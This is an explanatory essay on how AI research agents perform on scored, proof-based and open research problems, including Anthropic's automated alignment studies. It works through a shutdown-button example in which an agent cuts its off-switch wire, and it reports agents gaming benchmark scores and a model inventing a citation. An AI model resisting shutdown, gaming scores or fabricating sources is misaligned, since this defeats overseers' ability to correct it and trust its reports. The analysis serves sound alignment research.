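# How AI Research Agents of 2024–2026 Perform on Well-Posed and Ill-Posed Problems, and What This Implies for Conceptual Alignment Theory

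## Well-posed and ill-posed research problems, and what conceptual alignment theory is

An AI research agent is a language model that plans an investigation, writes and runs code, reads the results and writes up its findings, over many steps and with little human help. The model itself only produces text. A program called a scaffold or harness runs the commands the model writes, adds the output to what the model reads next, and requests another step. It also stores notes for the model and ends the run. The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so any measured result reflects the model and scaffold together.

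Between 2024 and 2026, AI research agents became good at improving a given score and proving precisely stated theorems, but they have done poorly on open research questions that come without a score. This difference matters particularly for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes handing a growing share of alignment research to AI agents as a leading proposal. Some of that research consists of experiments with a measurable target. Conceptual alignment theory is the part that tries to work out what the target should be and whether the terms people use for it are coherent.

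### From Hadamard's equations to Simon's architect

The term "well-posed" comes from mathematics. The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard (1865–1963) considered a problem well-posed if it had exactly one solution and that solution changed continuously with the data. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Hadamard, Jacques* (2008) traces the idea to his 1898 memoir on geodesics, the curves that a freely sliding particle follows on a surface. Hadamard found that on certain saddle-shaped surfaces, an arbitrarily small change in the starting direction of a geodesic that stays within a bounded region can produce a very different curve, such as one that runs off to infinity. Because nobody can know a physical starting direction exactly, the question "where does this particle end up?" has no usable answer, even though it is precisely stated.

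Mathematicians solve ill-posed problems by first changing them. For example, calculating yesterday's temperatures along a metal bar from today's is ill-posed, because tiny measurement errors lead to very different answers. The usual fix is to add an assumption, such as that yesterday's temperatures varied smoothly, and solve the amended problem. The assumption comes from whoever poses the problem, not from the measurements.

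Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, asked the corresponding question about problem solving in general. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, thought a formal definition impossible and listed six marks instead. A problem is well structured to the extent that it has them:

- There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
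- Some "problem space" can represent the starting state, the goal and every state that a solver might reach or consider on the way.
- The space can also represent the moves between states, both the legal ones and those that a solver might merely entertain.
- Anything that the solver could learn about the problem fits into one or more such spaces.
- If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the space reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
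- All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Very few problems meet these criteria. Proving a theorem in formal logic satisfies the demand for a definite test if there is a mechanical proof checker. But a person may prove the theorem by reasoning about the logic from outside, or by borrowing an idea from the proof of another theorem, and neither resource was in the original problem space. In chess, "best move" has an exact definition that no computer can apply in practice, so a program maximises an approximate evaluation of the position, which is a different problem. An architect designing a house starts with hardly any constraints beyond the client's needs and budget, and discovers the rest during the work. For example, thinking about the heating brings to mind the temperature the house must hold, the coldest day to expect and the heat the walls will lose. The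 design as a whole never becomes well structured, although each part does when the architect gets to it.

Simon concluded that the problems we meet in the world are ill structured problems (ISPs), and that well structured ones are "only ISPs that have been formalized for problem solvers". He granted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into giving problems a structure, but he rejected the claim that all the real problem solving happens there. If it did, he and Allen Newell had argued, only the first of a series of similar tasks would be a problem for anyone, since the later ones would already have a structure. That seems right to me, but it shows only that solving a structured problem is real work, not how the work divides between structuring and solving.

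Simon also saw no reason why machines would need a new kind of process for ill structured problems. He thought it would be enough for a solver to handle one well structured piece at a time, if it had a large memory that kept supplying new constraints and alternatives. A language model in a scaffold resembles that design closely enough to test his claim.

### Clear questions, checkable answers, adequate concepts

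For research agents, it is useful to define "well-posed" more loosely than Hadamard did. A research problem is well-posed when it has a clearly stated question, an agreed standard of success and settled key concepts. It is ill-posed when it lacks one or more of these, so part of the work is deciding what to ask. Problem framing means choosing the question, its concepts and the measure of success.

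A research problem can have three properties that are easy to confuse. Its question can be clear. Its answers can be checkable, meaning that someone can verify them reliably and with little effort. Its concepts can be adequate, meaning that they pick out what the asker cares about.

Kepler's conjecture, from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. For centuries the question was clear, the concepts were adequate, and everyone agreed that success meant a proof, but there were no checkable answers. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, but it relied so heavily on computer calculation that the referees, after years of work, could not certify all of it. Hales and his collaborators did not complete a version that a mechanical proof checker could verify until 2014.

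A problem's concepts can be flawed even when the other two properties hold. Bowkis and colleagues give the luminiferous aether as a case of collective misjudgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light waves travelled through this medium. "How fast does the Earth move through the aether?" is a clear question, and in 1887 Michelson and Morley built an apparatus that should have detected the motion, but the aether does not exist. Benchmarks can go wrong in the same way. A test of a model's honesty may have exact scoring rules and still measure something else, such as how well the model recognises tests of honesty.

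Checking can also be impossible for practical reasons. Whether a powerful model will do serious harm once deployed is a fairly clear question, but the most direct test is to deploy it and watch, which risks causing that harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) suggests that this lack of safe feedback from outcomes is one component of what alignment researchers call a fuzzy task.

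### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks comes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. In his July 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024), he described fuzzy tasks as ones that "might not have one crisp, correct answer". His examples were deciding which of two assistant responses is better, whether a statement is true, and whether a person came to harm during an AI agent's long series of actions.

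Bowkis and colleagues treat the distinction between well-posed and ill-posed problems as a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. At the crisp end, success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment. Tasks at the fuzzy end lack clear evaluation criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them, as they do about the implications of a research paper. Models can still be trained on some fuzzy tasks. For example, people cannot easily specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but they recognise one when they see it, and their judgements can be used to train a model. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when human judgement on it is also systematically flawed.

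*Benchmarking Real Work*, a two-part series on evaluating AI capabilities, distinguishes tasks that are fuzzy because their goal is unclear from tasks that are fuzzy because nobody can easily tell whether a clear goal has been met. The series also points out that fuzzy tasks seldom get into benchmarks because they are hard to grade, so benchmark results tend to overstate what models can do. Most benchmarks consist of outcome-gradable tasks, whose results a program can score without expert judgement.

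"Fuzzy" and "ill-posed" overlap but don't mean the same thing. Proving a theorem about a badly chosen definition is a crisp task, but the research problem behind it is still ill-posed. Work that looks crisp also has fuzzy parts. For example, an agent that searches another model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

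### Conceptual alignment theory

Conceptual alignment theory is alignment research that is mainly about finding the right concepts, definitions and arguments, and that neither experiment nor proof alone can settle. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest account of how it differs from neighbouring fields in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, which separates domains by how people evaluate work in them. In "number go up" domains, they use a quantitative metric. In normal science, they use experiments and formal methods, along with a good deal of interpretation. In conceptual research, they rely mainly on thinking and arguing, and no later result shows who was right. Carlsmith's standard examples of conceptual research are philosophy and futurism.

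This criterion does not depend on how deep an idea is. Relativity fundamentally changed the concepts of space and time, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test it. An idea can also become testable later. Carlsmith notes that some ideas about deceptive AI systems began as pure argument and became testable by experiment as models improved. His examples of conceptual alignment research include formalising concepts, identifying threat models and criticising safety proposals that nobody can yet test.

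One such problem is what it means for a model to "know" something that it does not say. Suppose a model reviews computer programs and approves one with a security flaw. Researchers then train a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, and find that the classifier can tell flawed programs from sound ones. Perhaps the model knew about the flaw if knowledge only requires that the information be present in a readable form, but not if the information must also affect what the model does. A third criterion is whether the model reports the flaw under some other prompt. These criteria can give different answers for the same model, so researchers must choose one before they can run an experiment that counts lies.

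Another question is what it would mean to have solved the alignment problem. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Carlsmith replaces the phrase with a list of conditions, including the ability to get a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligent AI.

### From a vague worry to a formal problem

Researchers have formalized a third problem, what it means for an AI to accept correction, further than most such problems. The informal worry is that a machine pursuing a goal may resist people who try to correct it, because a corrected machine will no longer pursue that goal.

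To make this precise, someone must first decide what counts as correction. The simplest choice is a button that signals the machine to shut down. This choice leaves out retraining, advice and partial correction, and the question of who has the authority to press the button.

The next decision concerns the machine. Suppose that it picks whatever action has the highest expected score. It makes a first move *a*, a press of the button then either reaches it or does not, and it acts again. Let *p(a)* be the probability that a press reaches it. Let *N(a)* be the best expected score on its normal task if no press arrives, and *S(a)* the best expected score for shutting down if one does. The value of the first move is then

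*V(a) = (1 − p(a)) · N(a) + p(a) · S(a)*.

The worry can now be derived. Suppose the machine's reward is *N* = 10 for the normal task and *S* = 0 for shutdown, and the button has a 0.3 chance of being pressed. Leaving the button alone gives an expected reward of 7. Cutting its wire lowers the reward for the normal task by 1 but still gives 9, so the machine cuts the wire. Raising the reward for shutdown above 10 reverses the incentive, and the machine gains by getting the button pressed.

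It remains to say what would count as a solution. One proposal is that the machine should gain nothing by changing *p*. Stuart Armstrong developed a way to achieve this under the name "utility indifference", and in the mid-2010s he and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, analysed its faults. In a simplified version, the designer adds a compensating payment of *N(a) − S(a)* whenever a press arrives. The value of the first move becomes

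*(1 − p(a)) · N(a) + p(a) · [S(a) + N(a) − S(a)] = N(a)*.

The probability *p* no longer affects the choice. Leaving the button alone is now worth 10 and cutting the wire is worth 9, so the machine doesn't cut the wire. The payment is fixed once the first move is over, so the machine still shuts down if the button is pressed.

Anyone with school algebra can check this proof. But suppose the wire frays by itself, and mending it would lower the machine's utility from 10 to 9. The machine then lets its own off-switch fail. It satisfies the definition but does not accept correction in the sense that prompted the inquiry. One way to fix the definition is to separate two things that *p* combined: whether people choose to press the button and whether pressing it works. The machine should then be indifferent to people's choice but have a reason to keep the button working. Even that may be wrong,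 since a machine indifferent to people's choice has no reason to warn them that shutting it down at that moment would be dangerous. The algebra doesn't show whether such a warning is interference or help.

### What humans supply

Humans can supply four things to a research agent: the question, the measure of success, the direction or method of work, and the judgement of the result. In the button example, a person supplied each of these, including the formal approach and the judgement that the result had missed the point.

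Weak-to-strong generalisation is the study of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Its usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR). If the weak teacher scores 60, the strong model scores 90 with full supervision, and a training method brings the strong model to 81 using only the teacher's labels, the method has recovered 21 of the 30 points, a PGR of 0.7. Humans devised both the research question and this measure. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, Claude agents that propose, run and refine alignment experiments, then worked to raise the PGR. It takes a further judgement to decide whether a high PGR is evidence about supervising a machine more capable than any person.

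Bowkis and colleagues expect the division of labour between humans and agents to shift as automation advances. Early on, humans would set targets and directions and judge what the evidence as a whole supports. Later, agents would invent the research paradigms and metrics, while humans would allocate resources and assess results, much as a funding body does.

The experiments of 2024–2026 fall at different points along this line, depending on which of the four inputs humans provided. Agents that received both a question and a score are at one end. Shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the question from an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the agent's work, are further along. Systems that choose their own questions are further still.

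## Research agents given a score to improve

In alignment research, AI agents have had their clearest successes on problems where people supplied both the question and a score. The agents work in a loop:

1. An agent reads the problem and any earlier results, and proposes a method, such as a new way of training a model.
2. It writes the code and runs the experiment, usually on a small model so that a run takes minutes or hours.
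3. It submits the result to a separate program, which returns a score.
4. It posts its findings and code where other agents working on the same problem can read them.
5. It uses the scores, its own logs and the other agents' posts to decide what to try next, and starts again.

Researchers call this hill-climbing. Since no person has to judge each attempt, a team of agents can make hundreds in a few days. But the agents improve whatever the score measures, which may not be what the researchers care about.

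### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a team of automated alignment researchers (AARs) working on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the strong student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The agents had to find the best way to train the student, and they could see the teacher's fallible labels but not the correct ones.

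Their score was the performance gap recovered (PGR). If *A* stands for accuracy on the test questions, then

*PGR = (A(method) − A(teacher)) / (A(ceiling) − A(teacher))*,

where the ceiling is the accuracy that the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 puts the student at 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 puts it at 79.4%.

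Those accuracies are invented, but the two PGRs are real. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents had advantages in this comparison. The two authors tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the authors worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours together, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring program as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, the data used to choose between methods. Part of the 0.97 may therefore come from selecting lucky results.

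Tests on other tasks are better evidence that the agents found something real. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to checking mathematics answers and computer code, retuning the settings but leaving the methods unchanged. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the scores. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before any training, which were much weaker on code.

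Wen and colleagues adapted one method to Claude Sonnet 4.0 in Anthropic's production training system and found no clear benefit. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, uses this estimate and the student's own leaning to correct the labels, and trains the student on the result. It raised the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's own leanings between pairs of replies were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured these leanings too crudely, and they tried only this one idea.

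Anthropic's summary calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues list its PGR as 0.78. So the method with a PGR of 0.97 may never have had a production test. Either way, Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with. A high PGR on one small model is therefore only weak evidence about supervising systems more capable than people.

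### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a task closer to everyday safety work. The agents retrained small open models (two to seven billion parameters) to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time. These included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output), deception and power seeking.

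In each run, four agents first surveyed the published literature. Five more agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Every method got about 30 minutes of training on a single graphics processor. Before training, the agent had to write a short paper on the method, and a monitoring model compared it with the code. The agents could not copy behaviour from a more capable model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

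Three to five public benchmarks supplied the score for each failure. For a benchmark *b* with a perfect score of 1, the fraction of the gap that a method closes is

*closed(b) = (score(b) − baseline(b)) / (1 − baseline(b))*,

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. This resembles PGR, except that the ceiling is perfection instead of a measured result. The overall score is the geometric mean: multiply the *n* fractions together and take the *n*-th root. Suppose that a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks. The ordinary average is 0.57, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.064, which is 0.4. If the method leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline, the overall score is zero. An agent therefore can't make up for a failure on one benchmark by doing very well on the others.

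Chen and colleagues added tests that the agents could not optimise against. They kept one benchmark per failure hidden and ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents multi-turn scenarios to draw out bad behaviour from another. They also used the same methods to retrain larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. They rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

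According to Anthropic's summary of the August study, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Audit results improved in almost every case, and the gains carried over to the larger models. This is much stronger evidence of transfer than the April study gave.

The check for damage was fairly weak, though. It rejected a method only when the drop in score exceeded the margin of error, which was roughly 11 to 13 points for instruction-following. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that a model's abilities are unchanged.

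For comparison, they collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had published on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of search.

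However, the researchers could not run their ideas, see the scores and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the damage check and scored above zero. Under a geometric mean, an idea scores zero if even one benchmark fails to improve, and a single trial run would have revealed the problem.

The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would still be about 8 points above the true value on average. The hidden benchmarks and audits rule out luck as the whole explanation for the agents' results, but the size of their lead over the researchers remains uncertain. For example, in Anthropic's figures for deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across runs, against an average of 20% for six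 researchers' proposals. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues also tried a case closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, the agent closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit. The released model reached 72% after Anthropic's full training. In this trial the agent was improving the model's score on the audit itself, so the audit could not also serve as an independent test.

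### When the measure is too narrow

The same study contains direct evidence that the quality of the human-made measure matters. Chen and colleagues ran a team on prompt injection with one benchmark as its score instead of several. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two prompt-injection benchmarks the team had never seen, it closed −11.9% (the model did worse than before training) and 2.0%.

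They repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on a larger scale. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. In the three teams, the typical agent closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on its own benchmark. But each team's winning method changed the average score on the unseen tests by less than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The agents raised their scores by finding ways to do well on one set of questions. Their underlying behaviour had hardly changed, but this showed only on the other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues recommend using as many benchmarks as possible, because it is hard to foresee which one will produce a general improvement.

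The conditions attached to a score also matter. In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week making a 32-billion-parameter model safer on ten dimensions at once. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0, but Chen and colleagues' rules disqualified it because the model refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed scored 21.6. If nobody had measured refusals, a less useful model would have looked like a success.

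Even a broad measure may stop being informative near the top. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points in the ranking for deception, using a scale where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. The difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. They tested only four methods on each of two failures, and they present the result as an open question.

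In both of Anthropic's studies, some agents also raised their scores without solving the problem that the scores were supposed to represent.

These experiments compare a narrow human-made measure with a broader one. No agent could choose its own benchmarks, so the experiments don't compare human measures with ones that agents devise. The results support the claim that someone must get the measure right, but leave open whether that has to be a person.

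### Do agents need human directions?

The two studies seem to disagree about how to direct the agents' work. In April, Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. One team shared a prompt, while each agent on the other team had its own deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) or reweighting the training data. The team with separate starting points improved faster and finished with a higher score. The agents with the shared prompt soon converged on a few ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, but they still reached almost three times the human baseline.

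More detailed guidance seemed to hurt agents' performance. Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding, testing and full training. When free to choose their own process, the agents ran a small experiment first and moved on to full training only if the idea's main assumption held. Agents also did much worse when they worked from a large pool of specific ideas written in advance. These findings are preliminary because they come from development logs, not full-scale experiments. Claude wrote the pool of ideas, so the result is weak evidence about specific ideas from human experts.

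In August, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's written proposal with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a proposal had to implement it faithfully first, but could then modify or abandon it. The two groups performed about equally well.

A further experiment on jailbreaks tested whether giving agents different ideas would improve their results. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea shared by all five agents, and seven received a different idea for each agent. Neither kind of guidance improved the results, and the unguided teams did slightly better.

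To see why, Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families and measured their variety by Shannon entropy, which is zero when every method belongs to one family and 3 bits when the eight families are equally common. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams with a shared idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and all the teams were near 0.4 bits in the second half of the runs.

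Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict:

- **The form of the direction.** The April directions were hints that left the agents to invent a method. The August directions were complete proposals.
- **How long it lasted.** The April directions kept the agents working on different approaches. In August, the agents drifted towards the same approach whatever their starting points.
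- **What was already known.** The August agents began with a survey of published methods, and some of those methods worked well. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals used one published technique. In April, careful tuning of published methods had reached a PGR of only 0.23, so there was more to gain from looking elsewhere.
- **The amount of evidence.** The main April comparison involved one team per condition, so chance could account for some of the difference. The August comparison involved 60 runs.
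- **The model.** The August agents used a newer version of Claude.

No experiment distinguishes between these explanations. What is already known about a problem probably matters a good deal, because a team gains little from exploring widely when the literature already points to an approach that works. If so, human directions would be most useful on problems that few people have studied, and the August result would not apply to those problems.

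Chen and colleagues note that agents with and without a researcher's proposal all read the same human-written literature. The experiment therefore shows that one more human idea made no difference to agents that already had access to many, but it didn't test whether agents could do without human ideas.

Restricting the methods agents could use had a larger effect than suggesting a starting point. On sycophancy, agents free to choose their methods closed 26.4% of the gap. Agents limited to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, closed 4.5%, even though they could build any training data. Allowing one additional training objective raised this to 18.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

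### What people decided before the agents started

The agents did not choose the problem or the standard of success in either study. For the April study, researchers decided that a small model teaching a larger one was a useful stand-in for people supervising advanced AI. They picked a pair of models with a wide enough gap between them, built the datasets, removed the misleading patterns they could find, and adopted PGR as the score. They also gave the agents working code for the earlier methods.

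The August study depended on even more human preparation. Chen and colleagues chose and defined the ten behaviours that counted as failures. They admitted a benchmark only after inspecting about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses by hand. For each failure, they selected a model with plenty of room for improvement. They also chose the geometric mean, the hidden benchmarks and the limits on damage to other abilities. Even the "unguided" agents received instructions that explained what each benchmark measured and gave a one-line hint about how to improve on it.

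The benchmarks contain answers to conceptual questions. MASK, one of the tests for deception, counts a model as lying when, under pressure, it contradicts a belief it states in neutral conditions. The test therefore judges what a model knows but doesn't say by its reports under other prompts, rather than by information inside the model that never reaches its answers. An agent that improves the MASK score inherits this criterion, and more search won't correct the criterion if it is wrong.

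Wen and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. They also question how much "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying, will matter when agents can easily try many different ones. Their agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. The argument is reasonable for choosing methods under a fixed score, but it doesn't extend to choosing the score, because the agents would then have no result for judging which of their many attempts was best.

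Anthropic similarly cautions that the April problem was unusually well suited to automation because it had a single objective measure of success. Chen and colleagues point to failures too new or rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, which leaves an agent without a score to improve.

### Best runs and typical runs

A clear question and an objective score do not guarantee reliable work either. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, February 2026) tested agents on five problems from prominent machine-learning papers of 2025. For each problem, it removed the paper's new method from the published code but left the data, the scoring program and the older methods the paper had set out to beat. An agent running GPT-5 then had to devise its own method. It made three attempts at each problem, each limited to 12 hours and $10 in model fees.

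Only one of the 15 attempts beat the older methods. Garikaparthi and colleagues divided the agent's score by that of the paper's own method, so a ratio of 1 means equal performance. The ratio averaged 0.39, while the best of three attempts averaged 0.76.

These ratios make the agent look better than it was. On one problem, teaching a model new categories without making it forget old ones, the best attempt reached 0.94, but the older method that came with the problem would have scored about 0.99.

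The one successful attempt was at explaining predictions from time series. It scored 0.589 on one version of the main metric, against 0.463 for the published method. On a second version, the agent's best score was 0.525, below both the published method's 0.602 and the older method's 0.573. The combined result was still slightly better than the paper's.

Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best attempt on each problem another 12 hours and $10, but this did not help. The agent spent much of the extra time and money on retries and kept returning to the same ideas. On the problem about forgetting, more than 20 runs produced variations on one template. A hint about the missing method was not enough to fix the agent's performance either.

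These were 2025 models, and newer ones would probably succeed more often. But the gap between best and typical attempts also applies to Anthropic's results. The PGR of 0.97 is the best result of a nine-agent team, not a typical result for one agent. This gap matters less when a reliable score is available, because researchers can use it to pick out the best attempt, whereas without a score someone has to recognise the good attempt themselves.

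Two other benchmarks compare agents with human experts at improving AI systems. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave each agent a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant, and ten hours on one graphics processor to improve the model's score on a particular test. In the first version of the paper, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had trained. In a later version, the best agent scored 27.9%.

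More recent agents have come much closer. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5% on a single base model, against 44.8% for the developer's version, though these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier averages over four base models.

Agents do best on PostTrainBench when the target is narrow. One agent trained a small Google model to score 89% on a function-calling test, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Rank and colleagues point out that Google was training a general-purpose assistant, while the agent had to improve only one number.

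Results on this benchmark also complicate the April finding about fixed workflows. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that improved performance on PostTrainBench by adding structure to the agent's loop. Some organise the search for training data, and one defines explicit workflows for planning, training and evaluation. Structure may help when it gives agents better tools and records, but hurt when it forces every idea through the same steps.

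*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test because it requires new methods that work in several settings. In each of its 140 tasks, an agent must improve one component of a machine-learning system. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0, against 42.6 for the strongest human methods. It beat those methods in robotics and optimisation but fell well short in most other areas. The weaker models were better at tuning existing methods than at inventing new ones. Lyu and colleagues tested models available by spring 2026, so the gap may since have narrowed.

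They found another case in which a partial measure misled the search. They gave two automated search systems the scores for two of a task's three settings and hid the third. The systems maintained or improved the visible scores while performance in the hidden setting fell.

In a separate experiment on training language models, Lyu and colleagues let agents divide a fixed computing budget among small and large trial runs as they chose, instead of giving them the standard three full-size runs. Four of the five models did worse with this freedom, and only GPT-5.4 improved. The question and the way the final result was scored stayed the same, but the agents now had to judge which experiments would be informative.

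## Mathematics: questions stated exactly

In mathematics, a proof takes the place of a score. It either establishes the stated claim or fails to, so an agent can't succeed by exploiting quirks in a set of test questions. Human experts still have to check the proof, or the agent has to write it in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that verifies every logical step mechanically.

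Many of the recent results concern the problems of Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. Most are about whole numbers or graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects these problems on a public website and marks each as open or solved.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

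In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini model, on 700 problems that the website listed as open. An automatic check flagged 212 of the answers as possibly correct, and human experts graded 200 of these. They found that 137 were wrong and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the intended question.

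In their abstract, Feng and colleagues count five of the 13 solutions as seemingly new and eight as already in the literature. The detailed classification in their revised paper gives four and nine. For problem 1105, Aletheia did little more than cite two earlier papers, and it invented publication details for one of them. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

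Their longest example is problem 75, which concerns infinite graphs. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its vertices so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. An independent set is a group of vertices with no edges between them. As stated on the website, the problem is whether a graph can have chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, even though all its large finite pieces contain big independent sets, meaning that for every ε > 0, each piece with *n* vertices has an independent set of more than *n*^(1−ε) vertices once *n* is large enough.

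Aletheia answered yes, as follows:

1. A 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson provides a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours although its finite pieces need very few. With a suitable choice of graph, any piece that needs *k* colours (for *k* of at least 3) has at least 2^(2^(*k*−3)) vertices.
2. It follows that a piece with *n* vertices needs at most log₂(log₂ *n*) + 3 colours. For a million vertices, this is seven colours.
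3. Vertices of the same colour form an independent set. The most common colour in the million-vertex piece must cover at least a seventh of the vertices, or about 143,000.
4. The number of colours grows more slowly than any power of *n*, so the independent set eventually exceeds *n*^(1−ε), however small ε is.

This argument is correct, but Erdős meant to ask for a graph that also has only ℵ₁ vertices. The theorem, as Aletheia used it, does not limit the number of vertices. Erdős left the condition out of a 1995 paper, and the website copied that paper accurately.

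A second Google model answered a stronger version of the website's question by proof, using a graph with more than ℵ₁ vertices. That graph could not have settled the intended question. The proof was essentially the same as one that Erdős and two co-authors published in 1982, and Feng and colleagues couldn't tell from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the argument or copied it.

They learned about the missing condition only by consulting outside experts. A similar flaw in an earlier case, problem 124, was easier to spot because the answer followed trivially from known results. Problem 75 had a respectable proof, so the answer gave no sign that the question was wrong.

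### Unpublished research questions

Open problems make it hard to separate an agent's ability to solve problems from its ability to find old solutions. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues avoided this in *First Proof* (2026) by publishing ten questions from their own research that they had answered but not yet posted anywhere. Most were lemmas, intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem.

The eleven mathematicians stress that this tests only the last and best-specified stage of research. Earlier stages include choosing what to study, making definitions and developing theories. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, for example, depended on William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton's equations for how such objects change. One of the ten questions required the solver to supply a definition and to state a theorem as well as prove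 it, but it named both the object to define and the kind of theorem to state.

The first batch had no formal grading. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collected ten more problems and ran four AI systems on them without human help. About 30 specialists refereed the 39 anonymised solutions, with two or three assigned to each. A solution passed if its final verdict was "essentially flawless" or "minor revisions".

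| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. ProofCouncil submitted only nine solutions because of a technical fault, and Momus's developers reported that timeouts had corrupted its run.

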